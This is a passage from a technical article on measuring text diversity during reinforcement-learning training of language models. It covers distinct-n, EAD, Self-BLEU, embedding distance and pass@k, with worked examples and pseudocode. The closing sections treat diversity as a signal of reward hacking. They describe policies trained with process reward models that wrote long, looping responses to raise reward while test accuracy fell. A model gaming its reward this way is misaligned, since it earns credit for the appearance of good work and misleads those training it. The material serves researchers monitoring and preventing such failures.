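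A higher ratio does not always mean better text. In the same results, an older translation-based system reached 0.351, but human judges preferred the replies with a ratio of 0.270.

### Two statistics called "unique"

"Unique bigrams" can mean all the different bigrams in a text or only those that occur exactly once, and RL tools log both. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) describes RL4LMs, an open-source library for RL on language models. The library's diversity metrics include Distinct-2, the number of different bigrams divided by the total number of bigrams, and a count of the bigrams that appear only once in all the generated text, which the paper's results list as Unique-2.

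The sentence about four has eight different pairs, seven of which occur exactly once. With two copies in the pool, there are still eight different pairs, but none occurs exactly once, so Unique-2 drops from 7 to 0 while the pooled ratio drops from 0.889 to 0.444. Unique-2 also depends on how much text the policy generated, because it is a count with no denominator. Doubling the evaluation set usually raises Unique-2 even if the policy hasn't changed.

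In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, with a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. The values below show how the measures changed, averaged over five training runs.

| | GPT-2 before training | PPO with a KL limit of 0.1 | PPO without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score | 0.489 | 0.602 | 0.838 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
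| Distinct-2 | 0.294 | 0.278 | 0.197 |
| Unique-2 | 47,620 | 45,158 | 31,181 |

Without the limit, the policy learned to write stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. Distinct-2 fell by 33% and Unique-2 by 35%, but distinct-1 fell by only 19%. Stock phrases use ordinary words, so the repetition is easier to see in word pairs than in single words.

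These ratios are low because each is computed over a lot of pooled text. GPT-2's continuations contain 47,620 pairs that occur only once, so there are at least that many different pairs. At a ratio of 0.294, the continuations must contain at least 160,000 pairs in total.

### Why longer text has a lower ratio

The ratio falls as a text gets longer, even though Li and colleagues divided by the amount of text to remove the effect of length. Each additional word adds one to the denominator, but it adds to the numerator only if it forms a new pair, and new pairs become less common as the text grows.

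The simplest case is a source that draws tokens at random from $V$ equally likely types (a type is a distinct token, however often it occurs). A single draw misses a given type with probability $(V-1)/V$. All $C$ draws miss it with probability $((V-1)/V)^C$, so the type appears at least once with probability $1 - ((V-1)/V)^C$. Adding this up over all $V$ types gives the expected number of different types:

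$$\mathbb{E}[N] = V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right].$$

With $V = 1{,}000$, the expected ratio changes as follows.

| Tokens drawn ($C$) | Expected different types | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.2 | 0.952 |
| 300 | 259.3 | 0.864 |
| 1,000 | 632.3 | 0.632 |
| 10,000 | 1,000.0 | 0.100 |

The source is the same in every row. For the pooled ratio, sampling more responses has the same effect as writing longer ones.

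Real text behaves similarly. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) traces the problem to a 1944 study of children with communication disorders. Researchers measured the children's language by the share of different words, which fell as a child spoke more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) finds that all the diversity scores it considered correlate moderately to strongly with text length.

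Responses often get longer during RL training, in healthy runs as well as hacked ones, and the added length tends to lower the raw ratio. A fall in the ratio could therefore reflect only longer responses. But if a policy starts giving shorter, more formulaic answers, the shorter length raises the ratio and can hide the repetition.

### Adjusting for the expected count

*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) proposes a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD. It divides the number of different tokens $N$ by the number of different tokens expected in a text of that size, instead of by the total number of tokens $C$.

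The exact expectation depends on how likely each word is to be absent from every response, which is impractical to calculate. Liu and colleagues therefore use the expectation for equally likely types, which is the highest possible for independent draws. They assume that the true expectation is roughly proportional to it at every length. This gives

$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

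Suppose $V$ is 1,000. One text has 90 different tokens out of 100, and another has 600 out of 1,000. The raw ratios are 0.90 and 0.60, but the adjusted values are 90/95.2 = 0.945 and 600/632.3 = 0.949, so the texts are about equally varied for their length.

An adjusted value can exceed 1. Liu and colleagues call this extremely rare, which is reasonable for the large pools of responses they had in mind, but it is common for single short responses. Any response that repeats no word has more different words than random draws would produce on average. With a vocabulary of 30,522, a ten-word response with no repeats exceeds 1 by only about 0.00015.

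To validate EAD, Liu and colleagues compared ten methods of generating dialogue on two datasets. Crowdworkers rated the diversity of groups of 15 responses, and the researchers measured how well distinct-1 and EAD correlated with the average ratings. They did not test versions of these metrics that count word pairs.

| Correlation with human ratings | Distinct-1 | EAD |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 |
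| DailyDialog, Spearman | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DailyDialog, Kendall | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| OpenSubtitles, Pearson | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| OpenSubtitles, Spearman | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| OpenSubtitles, Kendall | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while the other two compare only rankings. EAD does better in every row, but this is weak evidence. Each correlation is computed from only ten points, and a Pearson correlation of 0.70 then has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.92. On DailyDialog, one method had by far the highest value on both metrics and the highest human rating. Recalculating from the paper's table without that method lowers the Pearson correlations to 0.34 for distinct-1 and 0.40 for EAD.

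The instructions to the crowdworkers also favored EAD. The crowdworkers were told that new words are harder to add to a longer sentence and were asked to judge whether a sentence was diverse for its length, so their judgements should agree better with a metric that adjusts for length. The average response length ranged only from about 8 to 11 words across the methods. RL can make responses several times longer, and the study provides no direct evidence about changes of that size.

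### The uniform-draw assumption and the choice of V

Word frequencies vary widely, which can make the adjustment fail. For example, if 100 words in a 1,000-word vocabulary account for 90% of the text and the other 900 account for 10%, with equal probabilities within each group, the expected number of different words is 69.5 after 100 draws and 194.6 after 1,000.

| Tokens drawn | Raw ratio | EAD with $V = 1{,}000$ |
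|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.695 | 0.729 |
| 1,000 | 0.195 | 0.308 |

The adjusted value still falls by more than half, although the source hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues found that EAD held steady as text from an artificial source grew longer. But their formula for that source gives nearly every word almost the same probability, so the test was unlikely to expose a problem with assuming equal probabilities. Their tests on real conversations are better evidence. They report that on several datasets, EAD stays consistent as length increases while the original metric declines.

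They also advise first checking how the score varies with length on one's own kind of data. They mention that the score declines for longer texts on Twitter, but it isn't clear whether they mean the original score or the adjusted one. The advice is sound either way, and a team can follow it by cutting the starting model's responses to several lengths and plotting the score against length.

The other difficulty is choosing $V$. Liu and colleagues recommend a common value such as 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT, and state that the choice makes little difference above about 30,000. That holds for small samples. For 1,000 tokens, changing $V$ from 30,522 to 50,257 (the value in the usage example on Hugging Face) changes the result by less than 1%. But for a pool of 100,000 tokens, 10,000 of them distinct, EAD is 0.34 with the smaller $V$ and 0.23 with the larger.

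No natural value exists for pairs. A vocabulary of 30,522 words allows about 932 million ordered pairs, but most never occur in English. Suppose a pool has 100,000 pairs, of which 30,000 are distinct.

| Assumed number of possible pairs | Expected different pairs | EAD for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 932 million | 99,995 | 0.300 |
| 500,000 | 90,635 | 0.331 |
| 50,000 | 43,233 | 0.694 |

The adjustment more than doubles the ratio with the smallest value of $V$ but barely changes it with the largest, because random draws from 932 million pairs almost never repeat. The published code computes EAD only for single words, so it needs no $V$ for pairs. A team could estimate $V$ from a large sample of its own text, but that estimate would also grow with the sample size.

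### Using the same amount of text

A simpler remedy is to compare equal amounts of text, which requires no assumption about word probabilities and no value for $V$. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) did this in *RLCD*, which presents a method for generating preference data without human labels. They cut every response to at most 20 words, pooled 10,000 words from each model, and computed the percentages of distinct words, word pairs and word triples in each pool. On prompts that asked for help or advice, average response length ranged from 34 to 118 tokens across models, so ratios from the full texts would have been hard to compare.

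| Pooled distinct-2, % | Prompts testing harmlessness | Prompts asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA model | 74.0 | 76.5 |
| After RLCD, 7B version | 42.5 | 80.9 |
| After RLCD, 30B version | 68.8 | 80.9 |

Both versions train the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the labels give the size of the model that wrote the preference data. Yang and colleagues attribute the 42.5 to repetitive wording in refusals, which were often the correct response. Length does not explain it, since every model contributed the same number of words. Human judges rated answers from the model that scored 42.5 less harmful than the original model's.

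Because responses are cut at 20 words, the ratio measures only their openings, where refusals and greetings are most formulaic. It also misses a policy that begins normally and then repeats itself for several hundred words. Cutting at 200 words would catch more of this repetition, provided the responses are long enough.

Responses can still differ in length under a cap. If one checkpoint writes 20-word responses and another writes 10-word responses, filling a budget of 10,000 words takes 500 responses from the first and 1,000 from the second. The second pool then contains twice as many openings, which may lower its ratio. Cutting every response to the same length solves this but excludes responses shorter than that length.

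*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) takes the stricter approach when it compares bigram overlap between correct responses to the same question. It uses the first 128 or 512 words of each response, and includes a question only if both models gave at least two correct responses that long. The models are therefore compared on the same questions at each length, but the set of questions differs between the two lengths. In an RL run, a rule like this could drop the very prompts on which the policy has started to give short, stereotyped answers. The team should log the share of responses the rule drops, since a change in that share is also informative.

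The mean segmental type-token ratio (MSTTR), an older measure that RL4LMs also logs, divides the text into windows of, for example, 50 words and averages the share of different words in each window. This removes most but not all of the dependence on total length. In a comparison of systems that wrote restaurant descriptions from data, *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) found that MSTTR was typically higher for systems with longer outputs, and attributed this to the fixed window. A likely reason is that a 50-word window covers several short outputs, which repeat one another's phrasing, but only one or two long ones.

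### What to hold constant between checkpoints

A change in the ratio can be attributed to a change in the policy only if the ratio is measured the same way each time, so several settings have to be fixed before the run and used for the starting model too.

- *Tokeniser.* Take "Great answer. A great answer." If a program splits it at spaces and keeps capitals and punctuation, its four pairs are all different and the ratio is 1. If the program lowercases the text and removes punctuation, "great answer" occurs twice and the ratio is 0.75.
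- *Prompts.* The 7B version of RLCD had a ratio of 42.5% on one set of prompts and 80.9% on another. A pool that mixes the two would change whenever the proportions did, even with the same policy.
- *Sampling settings.* These include the temperature, which controls how often the policy picks less likely tokens, and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens altogether. Li and colleagues' standard model had a distinct-2 of 0.107 when it searched for the most likely whole reply, and 0.148 when it simply chose the most likely word at each step. The ratio rose by 38% without any retraining.
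- *Number of responses.* A pooled ratio from 300 responses isn't comparable with one from 600. The number of responses per prompt matters as well, because answers to the same prompt share more phrases.
- *Truncation.* Both the maximum length during generation and the cut before counting affect the result. If the generation limit rises mid-run, the responses that used to stop there will get longer.

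*RL4LMs*, the AllenAI library from Ramamurthy and colleagues, uses separate sampling settings for evaluation and training rollouts. Its example configuration evaluates the policy on the validation prompts every ten iterations, at a temperature of 0.7 and with 50 to 100 new tokens per response. A team can therefore adjust how the policy samples during training without changing how diversity is measured. The 50-token minimum also keeps very short responses out of the statistic, but it forces the policy to continue when it would have stopped, so the measured text isn't quite what users would see.

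Code, formulas and templates need their own rule. Programs reuse keywords and brackets, and long derivations repeat notation from line to line, so both lower the ratio for reasons unrelated to quality. Splitting at spaces makes "2+2=4" one token, while a tokeniser that separates symbols makes it five. If the policy writes more mathematics as training goes on, the ratio will change because the mix of text types has changed.

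A required template can substantially lower the pooled ratio without changing the per-response average. Suppose 100 responses have 100 pairs each, and all 10,000 pairs are different. The policy then learns to include a fixed heading and closing line that take up 20 of the 100 pairs in every response. The pool now has 100 × 80 + 20, or 8,020, different pairs, so the pooled ratio drops from 1 to 0.802, while the per-response average stays at 1. If the reward includes a bonus for correct formatting, a drop like this early in the run may only mean that the policy has learned the format.

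The cleanest solution is to remove the template and compute the ratio separately for prose and for code or formulas. It is also defensible to leave everything in, as *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces* does with case and markup, provided the rule never changes. A team that keeps the raw responses from each evaluation can recompute the whole curve if it later finds a better rule.

### Pseudocode

The following procedure keeps exactly `L` tokens per response and `M` responses per checkpoint, so every checkpoint contributes `M × (L − 1)` pairs. `L` must be at least 2.

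```
function bigram_statistics(responses, L, M):
    kept = []
    for each response in responses:
        tokens = tokenise(remove_template(response))
        if length(tokens) >= L:
            append first L tokens to kept

    share_kept = length(kept) / length(responses)
    if length(kept) < M:
        return "too few long responses", share_kept
    kept = random_sample(kept, M, fixed_seed)

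    pool = empty table of counts
    ratios = []
    for each tokens in kept:
        pairs = [(tokens[i], tokens[i+1]) for i from 1 to L-1]
        append number_of_different(pairs) / (L-1) to ratios
        for each pair in pairs:
            pool[pair] = pool[pair] + 1      # starts at 0

    per_response = mean(ratios)
    pooled       = number_of_keys(pool) / (M * (L-1))
    seen_once    = number of pairs with pool[pair] == 1
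    return per_response, pooled, seen_once, share_kept
```

The worked examples can test the code, since both texts have exactly ten words. With `L = 10` and `M = 1`, the sentence about four should give 0.889 for both ratios and 7 for `seen_once`, and the repeated "great answer" should give 0.222 for both ratios and 0 for `seen_once`. Two copies of the sentence about four with `M = 2` should give a per-response ratio of 0.889, a pooled ratio of 0.444 and 0 for `seen_once`.

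## Diversity within a response, across samples and across prompts

A policy can lose diversity by repeating itself within a response, giving nearly the same response each time it answers the same prompt, or using one template for all prompts. Any of these can lower the pooled ratio, so the meaning of a drop depends on which responses are pooled.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used two different pools. For a diversity measure $D$, with $K$ responses $y_{i1}, \dots, y_{iK}$ to each of $N$ prompts, they computed

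$$D_{\text{per-prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(\{y_{i1},\dots,y_{iK}\}), \qquad D_{\text{across-prompt}} = D(\{y_{11},y_{21},\dots,y_{N1}\}).$$

The per-prompt value compares responses to the same prompt, then averages over prompts. The across-prompt value compares one response from each prompt.

Suppose a policy answers 10 prompts 10 times each, and every response has 100 word pairs (bigrams). The table gives the unique bigram ratio for four versions of this policy. One never repeats a pair, one uses every pair in a response twice, one gives the same answer all 10 times it answers a prompt, and one takes 60 of the 100 pairs in every response from a shared template.

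| | Within a response | Per-prompt pool | Across-prompt pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every pair twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed answer to each prompt | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Shared template | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The per-response ratio misses both the fixed answers and the template. The across-prompt pool misses the fixed answers because each prompt still gets its own. Diversity in the per-prompt pool falls in every case, so a team that logs only that value can't tell whether the policy is repeating a template or has settled on one good answer per question.

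### Other measures of repetition

$D$ can be the unique bigram ratio or one of several alternatives that count different things as repetition. The two ten-word texts from the previous section can illustrate some of these alternatives.

The *n-gram repetition rate* is 1 minus distinct-n, the fraction of n-grams (sequences of $n$ words) that are distinct. With three-word sequences, the rate is 0 for "the answer is four because two plus two is four" and 0.75 for "great answer" repeated five times. When computed within each response, it detects loops but not identical responses across samples.

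The *longest repeated substring ratio* is the length of the longest passage that occurs at least twice in a response, divided by the length of the response. In the sentence about four, that passage is "is four", which gives 2/10, or 0.2. In the repeated "great answer", words 1 to 8 match words 3 to 10, which gives 0.8, or 0.4 in programs that don't count overlapping copies. The ratio works well for detecting a response that gets stuck repeating itself or copies a whole paragraph, but it misses repetition made up of many short phrases.

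*Self-BLEU* scores each response with BLEU, using the other responses as references, and averages the results. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in the references, so a high Self-BLEU means low diversity. Programs usually count sequences of one to four words, but this example uses only one and two. "The answer is four" shares three of its four words and two of its three word pairs with "the answer is five", and the geometric mean of 3/4 and 2/3 is 0.71. Self-BLEU doesn't detect repetition within a response, since two responses that each repeat a different phrase can still score low. It also doesn't detect paraphrase, so "two plus two makes four" and "the answer is four" score 0 because they share no word pair.

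The *compression ratio* is the size of a text divided by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed it. Repetitive text has a high ratio. The team can measure repetition within a response by compressing it alone, or across samples or prompts by joining the responses into one file. Suppose ten responses compress to 1,000 bytes each when separate, but to 4,000 bytes when joined. The joint file is 6,000 bytes smaller than the separate files combined, mostly because the responses share wording. gzip only finds repeats within 32 kilobytes of each other, so it can miss a template if the responses containing it are farther apart in the file.

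Of the measures in this list, *mean embedding distance* comes closest to comparing meaning. An encoder, usually a small neural network, turns each response into a vector. The distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, averaged over all pairs to give the mean. If three responses have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the mean distance is 0.2. A related measure, the Vendi score, converts the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. The score is 1 if all the responses are identical and $K$ if all $K$ are unrelated. Two responses with a similarity of 0.8 have a score of 1.38. Embeddings mostly miss loops inside a response, and they can miss a shared template when the topics differ enough.

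*Policy entropy* measures the variety of next-token choices, not of finished texts. Suppose a 100-token response has 20 places where the policy chooses between two equally likely synonyms, and every other token is certain. Average entropy is 20 × 0.693/100, or 0.139 nats, and the policy can write about a million different texts that all mean the same thing. If the policy instead makes one choice between two equally likely, opposite answers and every other token is certain, average entropy is only 0.007 nats, even though the possible texts now differ in meaning. EleutherAI's *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also distinguishes these two kinds of diversity, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

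| Measure | Cost | Usual effect of longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram repetition rate | counting only | rises |
| Longest repeated substring ratio | low, with a suffix array | falls, unless the response loops |
| Self-BLEU | grows with the square of the number of responses | rises |
| Compression ratio | one gzip pass | rises |
| Mean embedding distance | one encoder pass per response | no fixed direction |
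| Policy entropy | almost free during training | no fixed direction |

The longest repeated substring ratio falls with length because chance repeats grow much more slowly than the text. Embedding distance is limited differently, because many encoders process only the first few hundred tokens. For the other text measures, cutting responses to equal lengths helps, as it does for the bigram ratio. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity between models trained to follow general instructions. They suspected that their measures suited short outputs, while RL had made the responses longer.

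### What RLHF did to summaries

Kirk and colleagues ran their main experiments on summarisation, where outputs are short. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Reddit posts with human-written summaries, then trained it with PPO against a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

RL substantially reduced the diversity of responses to the same prompt, both in wording and in embedding distance. It reduced diversity across prompts much less. Choosing the best of 16 samples with the reward model, without any RL, left diversity across prompts about the same or slightly higher, so the reward model's preferences alone don't explain the reduction across prompts.

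The researchers repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of open models, and published exact values. EAD is the length-adjusted distinct-n measure, averaged here over sequences of one to five words.

| | OPT 125M, before RL | OPT 125M, after RL | OPT 6.7B, before RL | OPT 6.7B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt EAD | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Per-prompt embedding distance | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
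| Across-prompt EAD | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Across-prompt embedding distance | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

If all 16 summaries of a post were identical and had no internal repetition, the raw ratio would be 1/16, or about 0.06. A value of 0.07 therefore suggests that the 6.7B policy wrote almost the same summary each time it was given the same post. It still wrote different summaries for different posts, since neither across-prompt value changed.

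The across-prompt values fell clearly only for the smallest model. Its reward model agreed with human preferences 48.2% of the time, no better than guessing, so its training run hardly counts as healthy. A useless reward does not always lower across-prompt diversity. The reward model for the 350-million-parameter policy was about as bad, at 49.8%, but across-prompt EAD stayed at 0.87.

The larger runs look healthy mainly because automatic judges preferred their summaries. GPT-4 rated the LLaMA policy's summaries above those of its starting model, and a separately trained reward model did the same for the largest OPT policies. The human evaluation was small, with 100 comparisons across two models and two datasets. On Reddit posts, people preferred the RL policy's summary to the reference 48% of the time, compared with 40% for the starting model. On news articles, the rate was 30% for both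 the RL policy and the starting model.

### Phrases that most samples share

Pooled n-gram ratios can look normal while most of the samples for a prompt follow the same outline. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts from Llama 2 base models and from RLHF-trained chat models. In the chat models' responses, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the samples on average, and about a quarter of the samples shared a 25-word sequence. These shared passages, which the researchers call anchor spans, tend to appear in the same order from sample to sample, with varied text in between.

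The chat models' responses nevertheless contained about as many unique n-grams as the base models', but only because the researchers adjusted the sampling. They used nucleus sampling, which samples only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$, so a lower $p$ gives less varied text.

| Unique bigrams, Llama 2 70B | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.7$ | 21.34% | 14.70% |
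| $p = 0.9$ | 41.04% | 17.96% |
| $p = 1.0$ | 60.61% | 22.59% |

The comparison of shared phrases used $p = 0.7$ for the base models and $p = 0.9$ for the chat models. With those settings, both 7B models had 17.29% unique bigrams. When both 70B models used $p = 0.9$, the chat model had less than half as many unique bigrams as the base model. A team that keeps its sampling settings fixed would therefore notice a change of that size, but the unique-bigram ratio wouldn't show that the repetition was concentrated in a few long passages.

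A single shared phrase has almost no effect on the pooled ratio. Suppose 100 responses have 300 words each, which makes 29,900 pairs of adjacent words. A ten-word phrase contains nine pairs. If it appears in 60 responses, the 59 extra copies remove at most 531 distinct pairs, so the ratio drops by less than 0.02. Counting how many responses contain each ten-word sequence and logging the highest share is a better way to find such phrases. Applied to one response per prompt, the same count finds templates that the policy uses across prompts. The count misses phrases whose wording varies slightly, so Li, Shi and colleagues also aligned the responses with software that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences.

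The researchers argue that anchor spans help a model write long, coherent answers by making its own later text easier to predict. On its own text, an RLHF model gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for a base model. By that account, some loss of variety is part of what makes the model useful. But the study compared base models with finished chat models, so instruction tuning may have caused much of the difference.

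### How much of the loss comes from RL

Separating the effects of the training stages requires checkpoints from before and after each one. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, publish such checkpoints. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of them on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and measured the mean embedding distance between them as a percentage of the base model's.

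The Think version reasons at length before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct training on preference pairs, then RL with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to RL. The last column gives the change relative to the model that entered the RL stage, because a team would use that model as its monitoring baseline.

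| | Before RL, % of base | After RL, % of base | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 34 | 38 | +12% |
| Instruct | 39 | 34 | −13% |
| RL-Zero | 100 | 93 | −7% |

Most of the diversity loss came before RL. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in Think and 38% in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since Think learned from the outputs of only two other models. RL had much less diversity left to remove, and in Think it slightly increased diversity.

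These averages combine tasks with very different results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL stage of Instruct removed 37% of the base model's diversity. The RL-Zero models may have kept their diversity partly because training changed them little. They scored between about 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model.

Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can move in opposite directions during RL. The RL stage lowered EAD, an n-gram measure, on nearly all tasks, while embedding distance rose on most tasks for Think. A team that logged only n-gram statistics would have seen diversity fall and missed the slight increase in variety of meaning.

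Over the whole of training, the opposite happened. On story prompts, Think's EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use varied wording for much the same content. The base model's EAD may also be low because base models often loop when sampled at a low temperature, as they were here. Measuring repetition within each response would settle this.

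Some diversity is lost because the model makes fewer mistakes. A model that gets a question wrong in eight different ways has more varied answers than one that always gets it right. To separate this effect from narrowing among correct responses, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all responses and again among only the correct ones. Suppose the distance among all responses falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and the distance among correct ones falls from 0.22 to 0.10. Then 0.12 of the 0.20 fall, or 60%, is narrowing among correct responses, and the rest comes from removing errors.

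From the base model to the finished models, the genuine share of the diversity loss was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise formatting instructions, and less than 10% on the coding benchmark HumanEval. The HumanEval figure depends on the encoder, and Think's correct solutions were still rather alike when compared by program structure. A team with a sound checker should compute diversity on correct responses as well as on all responses, since only a fall among the correct ones means that the policy has lost ways of reaching a correct answer.

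### Why correct rewards still narrow the policy

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual training objective favours a narrow policy even when optimisation works perfectly. With reward $R$, reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

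for any two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt. A small difference in reward becomes a huge difference in probability when $\beta$ is small. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, the optimal policy prefers it by a factor of 7.4 at $\beta = 0.05$, the weight that Kirk and colleagues used. At $\beta = 0.01$ the factor is about 22,000, and at 0.001 it is about $10^{43}$.

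When two responses earn equal rewards, as correct answers do under a pass/fail checker, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a problem with a common method 18% of the time and a rare method 2% of the time, and fails the other 80%. With a small $\beta$, the optimal policy uses the common method 90% of the time and the rare one 10%. The entropy over these three outcomes falls by 42%, from 0.57 to 0.33 nats, even though every answer is now correct and the policy is not reward hacking.

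Other researchers attribute mode collapse to different causes. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points to the direction of the KL divergence. Standard RL uses the reverse form, which averages over the policy's own samples and so doesn't penalise the policy much for ignoring good answers it never samples. The paper proposes approximating the forward form, which does penalise this. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a forward KL penalty doesn't by itself produce a varied target either, and recommend raising the reward of good but unlikely answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards collapse comes from maximising average reward, and that the KL penalty only resists it.

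*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same optimal policy and shows that a KL penalty keeps the probability of every response above zero. The paper presents this as a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict the results above. But samples can still lack diversity, because a response with a probability of one in $10^{43}$ will never appear in them.

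The formula describes the result of perfect training, and real runs don't always match it. A larger $\beta$ should keep the policy closer to its starting model and so preserve diversity. But Kirk and colleagues tried several values and found that a stronger penalty lowered per-prompt diversity, and generally lowered quality too. More diversity isn't always better, either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL gave better results than forward KL in mathematics, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

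### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

Sampling can narrow the policy further than the formula implies. In the two-method example, there is an 85% chance that no rollout in a group of eight uses the rare method ($0.98^8$). Most updates can then reinforce only the common method, which makes the rare one less likely to appear next time.

Pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A policy with a success rate $p$ on a problem has a pass@$k$ of $1-(1-p)^k$. Unlike the other measures, pass@$k$ reflects variety only when it helps solve a problem. In the overtrained mathematics run from the first section, validation accuracy stopped improving after the fifth epoch. On two harder benchmarks, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports that average pass@1 went from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from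 75.2% to 70.6%.

The paper attributes this to which problems receive updates. If a problem has one success in eight rollouts, its estimated success rate is 1/8 and its pass@256 is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still make the policy narrower. A problem with a success rate of 0.001 has a pass@256 of only 23%, leaving much more room to improve. The run's updates went mostly to the easy problems, and the share of training weight on problems with at least seven successes in eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

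During standard training, the policy learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve, so pass@256 fell. When the researchers instead updated the policy only on problems with no successes among the eight rollouts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

Pass@256 requires too many responses for routine monitoring, since 300 held-out problems would need 76,800 per checkpoint. Pass@16 needs 4,800, and a team can use the same responses to measure embedding distance and phrase overlap.

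### How far diversity can fall without reward hacking

These studies were not designed to look for reward hacking, so a run counts as healthy here only if its measured quality rose or held steady. The change in per-prompt diversity varies widely among healthy runs. Diversity fell by about 90% in the largest OPT policy, from an EAD of 0.79 to 0.07, but average embedding distance changed by only 7% to 13% in the RL stages of Olmo 3, and in one version it went up. A limit based on one kind of run would therefore be useless for the other. The OPT policy, which was trained to summarise, learned from graded rewards and the Olmo models mostly from programmatic checks, which may explain some of the difference. Earlier training may also contribute, because most of the Olmo models had already lost much of their diversity before these stages.

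Across-prompt diversity fell much less. In the four OPT policies with at least 350 million parameters, EAD and embedding distance across prompts never dropped by more than 7%. On this evidence, a halving of per-prompt diversity would be unremarkable, but a 20% drop across prompts would be larger than in any of those four runs. However, these are old, small models on a single task, and a policy that learns a required format can lose more than 7% for harmless reasons.

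## When a change in diversity points to reward hacking

A fall in diversity is evidence of reward hacking only if hacked runs show it more often than healthy ones. Suppose 20% of a team's runs hack their reward, and repetition rises sharply in 60% of the hacked runs and 30% of the healthy ones. Out of 100 runs, 12 hacked and 24 healthy ones show the rise, so a run that shows it has a one-in-three chance of being hacked. Suppose also that the reference score stalls in 80% of the hacked runs and 10% of the healthy ones, whether or not repetition rises. Then an average of 9.6 hacked runs and 2.4 healthy ones show both signs, so a run that shows both has an 80% chance of being hacked.

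These rates are invented, and there are too few published runs to estimate real ones. But those runs show that repetition can accompany reward hacking, that exploits can leave diversity unchanged, and that diversity can fall or rise for harmless reasons.

### Repetition that earns reward

The clearest link between repetition and reward hacking comes from training on math problems. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. With two existing designs, PRM and PQM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy on test problems fell, and the responses became very long and repetitive.

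The way the rewards add up probably explains this. The training algorithm credits each token with the sum of the rewards from that point to the end of the response. A PRM score estimates the probability that a step is correct, so it is never negative and extra steps can only add to the total. A ten-step solution with a score of 0.9 per step earns 9. If the policy then adds 100 copies of a line that scores 0.3, the total rises to 39. The paper's method, conditional reward modelling, estimates the probability $h$ that a step contains the first fatal mistake and gives the step a reward of $\log(1-h)$. This reward is never positive, so repeating a line can't raise the total, and the policy trained this way did not fall into loops.

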